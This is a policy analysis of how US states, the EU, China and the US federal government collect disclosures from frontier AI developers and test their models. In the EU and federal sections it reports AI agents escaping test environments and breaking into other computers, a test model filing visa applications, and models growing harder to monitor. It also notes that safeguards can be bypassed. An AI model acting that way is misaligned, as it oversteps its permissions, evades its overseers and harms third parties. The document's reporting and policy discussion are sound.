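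The exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements. The published list leaves out only the contact details, so someone may be able to obtain the names of a private developer's owners unless a general exemption in the public-records law applies. This may well be intentional, since knowing who owns a frontier developer helps the public and would be of little use to someone trying to misuse a model.

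### How California differs

The two states require developers to publish almost interchangeable documents. Morrison Foerster finds that the laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore comply with both laws by writing a single framework, plus one report for each new model.

The two states differ more in how they handle confidential filings. California gives oversight to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York created a new office inside a financial regulator with a reputation for strict cybersecurity enforcement, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. An emergency agency has practice acting on urgent warnings, but a financial regulator probably has more experience reading companies' filings and noticing what is missing.

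Once a developer determines that an incident has occurred, it has three days to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California.

New York's shorter deadline gives officials a better chance to limit the damage, but after three days a developer may not know what went wrong. It may send New York an amended report when it learns more, but the Act doesn't require one. California's later deadline could produce a fuller first report. For a developer that must report to both states, the two deadlines work reasonably well together, because New York gets an early warning and California gets a more considered report.

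Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws amount to one standard or several. Mondaq calls New York's law another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal one. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the laws of New York, California and Illinois as a de facto national standard, with Illinois's SB 315 adding independent audits. Crowell & Moring's description seems more accurate for published documents, which are most of the work, but Mondaq's fits the filings better because a developer has to keep track of different offices and deadlines.

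### Whether the filings are too thin

The most serious objection to New York's plan is that DIGIT may receive summaries it can't act on. The Act doesn't specify how long a quarterly summary must be, which tests it should describe or how the developer should state the results. A company could write that it had assessed its internal models, found the risk acceptable and changed nothing. An official couldn't tell whether the company had reached that conclusion after months of testing or after one meeting.

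The official also couldn't do much about it. The Act requires DIGIT to review developers' incident reports but doesn't require it to review the summaries. It also doesn't expressly authorize the office to demand the assessment behind a summary, order another test or stop a company from using a model. DIGIT can refer the matter to the attorney general, who can seek penalties if a developer makes a false statement or violates its framework. But a summary might frankly describe a serious danger without revealing either violation.

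Supporters could reply that DIGIT can ask for more. The Act authorises it to make rules, and it may "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as providing further information after an incident or sending safety frameworks to the office. A rule could therefore make the optional amended report compulsory, or require developers to send DIGIT their frameworks without redactions.

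This power is valuable because it lets DIGIT start with a short summary and ask for more once it knows which details it needs. But its limits are uncertain, because a developer might argue that the section lets DIGIT consider a requirement without letting it impose one. DIGIT could answer that the same section authorises rules to implement the Act, and that there would be little point in considering a requirement it could never adopt. DIGIT seems to have the better argument, but a company facing an expensive new duty would have good reason to challenge it in court.

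The public-records exemption lists incident reports and internal-use assessments, but not unredacted frameworks. If DIGIT collected those frameworks by rule, it would have to rely on the general exemptions to keep them confidential, at least until the legislature added them to the list. Developers could fairly object to handing over their most sensitive pages with only that protection. DIGIT could instead require them to show the pages to an inspector on the developers' premises, if its rulemaking power extends that far.

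The office also needs people who can judge what they read. In September 2026 it had only just made its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its portal seven weeks later. Large developers pay its running costs in proportionate shares, so it may find money for specialists more easily than most new agencies. A state research centre at Binghamton University will help it review frameworks. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* warns that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it may be unable to help with confidential filings.

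The penalties also have a gap, because the attorney general can seek them only from large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model, but has little revenue, must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. The Act sets no penalty if it doesn't. The start-up also doesn't have to register or send quarterly summaries.

Some New York legislators already want to go further. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would cover the well-funded start-up. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, the bill would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer would have to certify filings. Fines would accumulate daily, so a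 30-day repeat violation could cost $90 million.

Certification might do the most for the least money. A senior officer who has to sign a summary will probably ask what supports it, and the company will then have to produce more than general assurances. But DIGIT wouldn't learn from the signature how the developer ran its tests. For that, the state would have to specify what the summary must contain or obtain the documents behind it.

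## The case for full documentation produced to a regulator: the European Union

The European Union specifies what a developer must write down about a model and lets its regulator obtain the documents. EU law has long required much the same for ordinary products, such as toys and lifts. A manufacturer compiles a technical file on how it designed and tested the product, keeps the file, and hands it over if an authority asks.

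This approach is appealing for AI because developers do most of the documenting and the government doesn't have to store every detail of every model. A developer that must document its tests also can't easily avoid an awkward question by saying it kept no record. The public sees only part of the documentation.

The law covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Their duties began in August 2025, but the office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

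### What developers must write down

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation. Developers of general-purpose models must describe each model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and release date. They must also explain their main design choices, where they obtained the training data and how they cleaned it, and how much computation and energy they used. McKernon and colleagues' registry would collect much less information about data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the most capable group.

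The Act calls that group "models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The developer of such a model must also document its evaluation strategy and results, including the criteria and metrics, and its attempts to make the model misbehave. An official who reads this should learn the scoring rule behind a result, which a summary published under New York's law can omit.

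A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model during training, much earlier than if registration were required only at public release. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a public registry of frontier models, but the Act doesn't specify what the list must include beyond each model's name, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets. A buyer might therefore learn nothing about a model's test results from the list.

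Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. Many have supplied only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### What the Commission can demand

Developers keep the full documentation until someone asks for it. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, what information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. New York's DIGIT has no express power to make such requests.

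According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access evaluators might need. They could send requests to the model through an API (a connection between computer programs), read the source code, examine the weights, or inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have. Officials could inspect the weights on the developer's machines without receiving a copy.

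The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logs that record what the evaluators do. This would prevent the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model to pass. But companies also use logs to notice intruders. If a thief stole an evaluator's password while the logs were off, it might be impossible to tell what the thief had copied.

CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, raised this objection to the draft regulation and suggested a controlled testing environment in which the logs would stay on. The final version lets the Commission disable logs only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This limit is reasonable, though it might be even better to keep the logs on and deny the developer's model-building staff access to them.

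CCIA Europe complained more broadly that the Commission had given itself unlimited access to companies' most valuable secrets, although the Act mentions APIs first. CCIA Europe wanted officials to rely on documents where possible, then on an API, and to seek deeper access only as a last resort.

The Commission has a good reply, because the Act also allows "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and the final regulation requires that access suit the purpose of the evaluation. An official who suspected that a company ran a version of its model internally without safeguards could learn little from the public version's API. For compliance checks, the Act already allows evaluation only after documents have proved insufficient. It sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk, where the delay from a long exchange of letters could be dangerous.

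CCIA Europe won some smaller changes. A developer facing a fine now has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, although the association had asked for four weeks. The Commission kept the power to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe had argued that the AI Act gives the Commission this power over AI systems but not over general-purpose models.

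### How the Commission must protect what it receives

Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, along with public security and the conduct of investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends the security and deletion rules to outside experts, which partly answers CCIA Europe's worry about what experts would do with secrets after their contracts ended.

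Neither Article 78 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to keep weights or detailed test records in a separate system. The EU's written rules therefore create a confidential tier for AI models but no clearly defined restricted tier. The implementing regulation does require developers to submit documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, so officials can tell who sent a file and whether anyone has since altered it.

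People in the EU can request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, but it must consider whether an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It can refuse without weighing that interest if disclosure would harm public security. Instructions for making a weapon would therefore have firmer protection than a trade secret, which seems right.

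Proceedings against a developer could also expose secrets, because the developer has a right to see the Commission's evidence and the file may include documents from competitors. The regulation therefore lets the developer's staff see redacted versions, while outside lawyers and technical experts whom the developer names in advance can normally read the originals. The Commission may require these lawyers and experts to read some documents at its offices, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them.

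If the Commission decides to disclose material that a company considers confidential, the company has one week to object. CCIA Europe said a week was too short for a large number of documents, but the Commission left the deadline unchanged.

### The Model Report

The Act leaves many details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

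Developers who sign the chapter on safety and security must give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk.

| Subject | What the Model Report covers |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do and tends to do, how the developer trained it, and how it differs from the developer's other models |
| Tests | All results relevant to systemic risk, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities |
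| Mitigations | The safety measures in place and their limitations |
| Security | Which attackers the developer aims to keep out, and how its protections achieve this |
| Release | Why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what could undermine that judgement |
| Outside assessors | Their available reports, or the developer's reasons for not using any |

The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use them to check whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because, for example, the testing software crashed. But if one attempt in fifty produced a working cyberattack, five random samples would have only a 10 per cent chance of including it. The Code therefore requires developers to add any attempt that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the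 AI Office can ask for more random samples.

The developer must submit the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, provided that it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The full report for a model released on Monday 1 March 2027 might therefore arrive on 22 March. If it describes a serious flaw that the interim report left out, many people could already be using the model.

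The developer can give the AI Office a public link or use a secure channel that the office specifies. The developer may redact the office's copy only if national security law requires it. The AI Office should therefore be able to read the security details that are blacked out in the published framework DIGIT sees. The office will also accumulate descriptions of the security measures that many leading developers use to protect their models, even though EU law leaves most other documentation with the companies until someone requests it.

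The public receives only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the risk assessment and the safety and security measures in general terms. Developers can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken those measures. An outside researcher may therefore know that a developer judged a risk acceptable without seeing the results behind that judgment.

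The Code has stricter reporting rules for stolen weights than New York's law does. A developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Theft of the weights counts as such a breach even if no one has been injured.

### The database of high-risk systems

The EU's database of high-risk AI covers applications in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and the underlying model may be ordinary. A company registers itself and its system before putting the system on the market, and public authorities that use such systems register too. Annex VIII lists the fields, most of which will be public.

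Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a secure non-public section, which contains less detail than the public section even though few people can open it.

| Information | Ordinary system | Police, migration or border system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name, market status and countries of sale | Public | Filed in secret |
| Intended purpose and functions | Public | Filed in secret |
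| Data the system uses and how it works, in brief | Public | Not filed |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if there is one | Public | Not filed |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Public | Not filed |
| Public authority that uses the system | Public | Filed in secret |
| Summaries of that authority's impact assessments | Public | Not filed |

Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these uses, usually data protection authorities, can read the secret entries. They can then ask for the full documentation. If a police or migration authority developed the system itself, the documents stay on its premises, and officials with the right security clearance can see them there immediately or get a copy.

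ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of European rights groups, objected in 2024 that the Act lets police and migration authorities avoid public scrutiny where people are most vulnerable. Suppose an asylum office uses software to help assess whether an applicant's evidence is reliable. The Act requires the office to tell the applicant that it uses the software, but neither she nor her lawyer could look it up in the database. A journalist couldn't find out how many asylum offices had bought the same product.

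Supporters of the secret section reply that a public list would help criminals avoid detection by showing them which tools the police have. This is convincing for a system that looks for smugglers at a border, but much less so for the asylum software, because the applicant already knows about it and isn't trying to hide from it. The Commission could publish the number of systems registered for each purpose in each country without naming the products. Journalists and legislators could then ask about those systems, at little risk to the police.

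The need to keep secrets from criminals also doesn't explain why supervisors receive so little. A short central entry limits the damage if someone breaks into the database, and supervisors can request the rest. But without a description of how a system works, they will find it harder to decide which documents to request.

The database won't contain much for some time. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, late technical standards and slow preparations by member states made the rules on high-risk systems more burdensome than expected. The amendment postponed the main deadlines, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and policing, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

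Only the listed uses go into the database, so companies will probably begin registering in earnest towards the end of 2027. Suppliers to critical infrastructure operators will register with national authorities instead. The delay doesn't affect the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers almost at once. It sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv had reported the requests on the 26th.

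Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the main safety question was how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. She says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received these questions. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. It sent a second set of questions, about copyright and training data, to a larger group.

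Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies may ignore a simple request about high-risk systems and other AI applications, but Article 91 requires model developers to answer. Euractiv reports that the Commission would still send another request before fining a company for not answering. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on models can reach 3 per cent of annual turnover.

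In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office was analysing the companies' replies by 9 November.

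According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety and security practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The requests produced answers, but a developer can't document an incident it hasn't noticed, and the regulator may not know to ask about one the developer has left out.

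Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

The same people said in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

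The power to examine a model is harder to judge, because there is no sign that the Commission has used it against either company. In May 2026, before the power took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model for cybersecurity work. By then, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep such access secure, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

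In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. An official who reads in a Model Report that a model failed a hacking test can judge whether the test was well designed, but would have to run it again to find out whether the model really failed.

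## The case for the state examining tests, code and weights itself

Supporters of direct examination think government scientists should routinely test models with their own questions. They disagree about how much access those scientists need. British and American testers mostly test running models before release, while a bill in the US Senate would let the government demand the code, training data and weights.

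Developers choose their own tests. Even an honest company has to decide which dangers to look for and when to stop looking, often with a release date approaching. An outside team has different ideas and no release date to meet. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A registry that relied on the companies' own tests might have missed them.

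Some dangers are also hard to judge without secret knowledge. Suppose a model gives detailed advice on building a nuclear weapon. Most of the developer's staff couldn't tell whether the advice would work, and the government scientists who could tell aren't allowed to explain why. But those scientists could test the model themselves and tell the company only that the result was worrying. Cyberattacks raise the same problem, because an intelligence agency won't tell a company which methods work best against well-defended networks.

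A released model's safeguards may also hide what it can do. If an official asks a public chatbot to write attack software and it refuses, the official learns only that the safeguard worked on that request. A criminal might find a wording that gets past it, and a thief with the weights could train the refusals away, as researchers did with Llama 2. To find out how bad that would be, testers need a version without safeguards. The developer could run that version on its own machines and let testers connect to it, so they don't necessarily need a copy of the weights.

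### China's filings

China has the most established system of state review, although it is aimed mainly at different kinds of danger. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the country's algorithm registry. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launching it. The registry publishes the company's name, the algorithm's name and type, a short account of how it works, and the product that uses it, but not the company's self-assessment of the algorithm's risks.

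Rules from 2023 require a more demanding filing for chatbots and other generative services offered to the public. The company sends a safety assessment to the regulator's provincial office before launch, and officials test the service with their own questions. They can also require the company to explain its training data and algorithms and to provide technical help with an inspection.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set the minimum for a company's own test since November 2025.

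| Type of question | Minimum number in the company's question bank | Result the model must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| General safety questions | 2,000 | Acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent of a sample |

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and culture, so it can't pass by avoiding politics.

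Fixed pass marks solve a problem with New York's law, which lets each developer decide what counts as an acceptable result. But under the Chinese standard the company still writes the questions and could fill the question bank with easy ones, so officials need to ask their own. The pass marks would also be far too low for the gravest dangers. A model that gave a usable answer to one weapons question in twenty would be alarming, yet it could still meet the 95 per cent refusal rate.

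The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern the content of a model's answers, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, or false information. Convergence Analysis describes the registry as primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 generative services by the end of 2024. This suggests that a state can review many models before release, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

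The public learns little about the results. The regulator publishes a list of accepted services that gives each one's model name, company, province, date and filing number. A user can confirm that a chatbot is on the list but can't see its scores or which questions it failed.

### What the United States required in 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to send the government their test results but not their models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so officials would learn of machines that could train such a model even if no training had begun.

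According to Convergence Analysis, developers had to report their training plans and who held the weights, and describe the physical and digital security around both, in addition to reporting test results. When the order appeared, no existing model was large enough for these requirements to apply.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Every quarter, a company would notify the department if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model or acquire a cluster above the same thresholds. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

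The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government can't disclose what it submits unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. Developers would therefore have had much clearer protection than New York gives to summaries of internal use.

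President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, so federal officials never received the regular reports it would have required. Even with those reports, officials would have been reading the results of tests that developers had designed and run.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much stronger power in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which also looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to take part and supply whatever the programme needed on request. The bill lists what this may include:

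- the model's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights or other adjustable parameters;
- its "interface engine or other implementation";
- detailed information about its training, architecture or other aspects.

A developer that refused couldn't release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for failing to register. The duties would begin well before release, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start training a model of this size as a developer.

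Officials would run classified tests, try to get past the model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would, and look for signs that it could escape human control. They would give each developer a report on the risks they found. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Officials would also draw up options for preventing or managing a superintelligent system, including nationalisation.

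The bill would let a developer release a model once the developer had taken part and supplied what officials requested, even if officials concluded that the model was extremely dangerous. Congress would have to decide later whether a bad result should stop a release. This makes the bill less intrusive than it looks from its list of materials, but the public might well assume that a model the government had examined was safe.

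The bill does give officials another way to delay a release, perhaps unintentionally. It sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no limit on the number of requests. A secretary who disliked a company could ask for the weights in March, the training data in May and more information on the architecture in July. The company would have to meet each request before it could release the model. A fixed period for requests, with an appeal to a court, would make this abuse much harder.

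Some other details of the bill need revision. It includes no rules for storing the weights or keeping the filings confidential, though a stolen copy of the weights could do more harm than the tests prevent. It calls for data on the likelihood of "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labour markets, which a laboratory test of one model can hardly measure. The secretary couldn't change the compute threshold without a vote of Congress, so more efficient models could stay below it for years.

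*S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a commentary from a chemical security blog, points out that the bill provides no new money and predicts that requiring companies to provide information, under threat of penalties, would grow into active regulation. The sponsors could hardly deny this, since they ask the department for a plan to regulate. But Congress would see several hundred days of test results before it voted on that plan.

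The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) had recorded no further action by June 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What testers receive by agreement

Without such a law, government scientists see unreleased models only if developers agree. The main testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that began under President Biden. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

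OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the office since the Biden administration. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also hand over new models for testing before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

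President Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It told officials to create classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

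The order does not require participation and bars the use of this programme as a licensing scheme. It provides for access to models but does not mention code or weights, and it requires safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies are taking part.

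Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test can catch a small model with dangerous abilities. But a developer can't calculate the result in advance, so it might spend months training a model before learning that the government wants to review it. The order also focuses on cyberattacks, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify for review.

Britain's AISI also depends on developers' consent and has no regulatory powers. According to Transformer, it has more than three times CAISI's staff and routinely finds vulnerabilities other agencies overlook. It appears to have more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

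The two countries used to publish some of their work together. In late 2024, their institutes issued joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering tests in biology, cyberattacks and software development. AISI still publishes research, and some of its findings also appear in developers' system cards. Those cards are useful, but the developer writes them and might leave out an embarrassing finding.

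In June 2026, US administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new order. The office has stopped publishing them but continued to test models internally.

The rules for the new programme are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished them by the beginning of August, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the federal public-records law for documents about the programme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information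 on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement.

### Federal measures since the White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies promised. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits. None of these layers requires a company to show its tests, code or weights to the government.

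The administration and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for stopping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will aim to have the board committee meet. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes.

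The administration has used firmer language about incidents. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted twenty visa applications through a public form, nineteen of them in August. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI, responded that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the statement named no penalty for companies that fail to report.

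The legal force of this demand is doubtful. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that an executive order can't create new mandatory rules or penalties unless a law already gives the government that power. A statement from a task force can presumably do no more. But a company that sells to the government may not want to risk refusing.

The Federal Trade Commission can compel answers. It is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to require documents and testimony from executives. The commission might obtain detailed test records this way, but only for conduct under investigation, so it wouldn't routinely see the next model before its release.

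The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the period began when Trump announced the force on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The force could recommend compulsory testing, although Trump has so far preferred what he calls "tremendous self-policing".

### Leverage and political use

Developers and civil-liberties groups worry that a government able to examine a model before release could use that power to pressure developers on other matters. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that the June order could allow the government to use its role in choosing early-access partners against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration".

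Anthropic's experience gives grounds for this worry. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars military contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. He had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

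That summer, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and customers suddenly lost a product they relied on. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Several of the president's advisers and some business leaders had more influence. The shutdown didn't depend on any registry or testing law, so refusing to create one wouldn't have prevented it. But a confidential test result would give officials a convenient reason for a similar decision, and outsiders couldn't check the result.

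De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release, and proposes limits on officials' discretion. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, set a maximum length for it and allow release by default when the time ran out. To restrict a model for longer, officials would have to cite their legal authority and explain their reasons in writing. The developer could appeal to another government body.

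She supports this with the history of export controls. For decades, the government published the technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware but kept its assessment methods classified, so companies knew when the rules applied to them without learning how officials would test their products. The same approach should work for AI. The government could announce that it reviews any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help, but keep the test exercises secret.

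These limits would make political interference easier to notice but wouldn't eliminate it, because a written reason can refer to a classified finding that only a few officials have seen. De Mooy therefore also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, as well as prompt public notice of any restriction. Publishing this information wouldn't reveal how to misuse a model.

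It also matters where the testers sit within government. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* fear that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

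Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since CAISI's test results had little influence when it was further from the White House. But if the same officials run the tests and decide what to do about them, it will be hard to know whether the evidence came before the decision. Publishing at least a summary of each test, as CAISI once did, would help.

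### Too few testers

A state that demands code and weights needs people who can examine them. CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. AP reports that its British counterpart's budget is about eight times as large, while Transformer puts it at nearly six times. The office has had no permanent head since Burns's successor resigned after a few months in the job.

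A large developer could currently overwhelm such an office by complying. A few dozen people might need far more than 30 days to make sense of the training data, several versions of the weights and every test record for a new model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give this work to the Energy Department, whose laboratories have more scientists and experience with classified research, but the bill would add no funds.

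Supporters can fairly reply that the shortage is a choice. Under the bill, a developer that refused to cooperate for ten days would owe at least $10 million, as much as CAISI receives in a year. Britain spends several times as much, although the leading companies are American. CAISI also has talented staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

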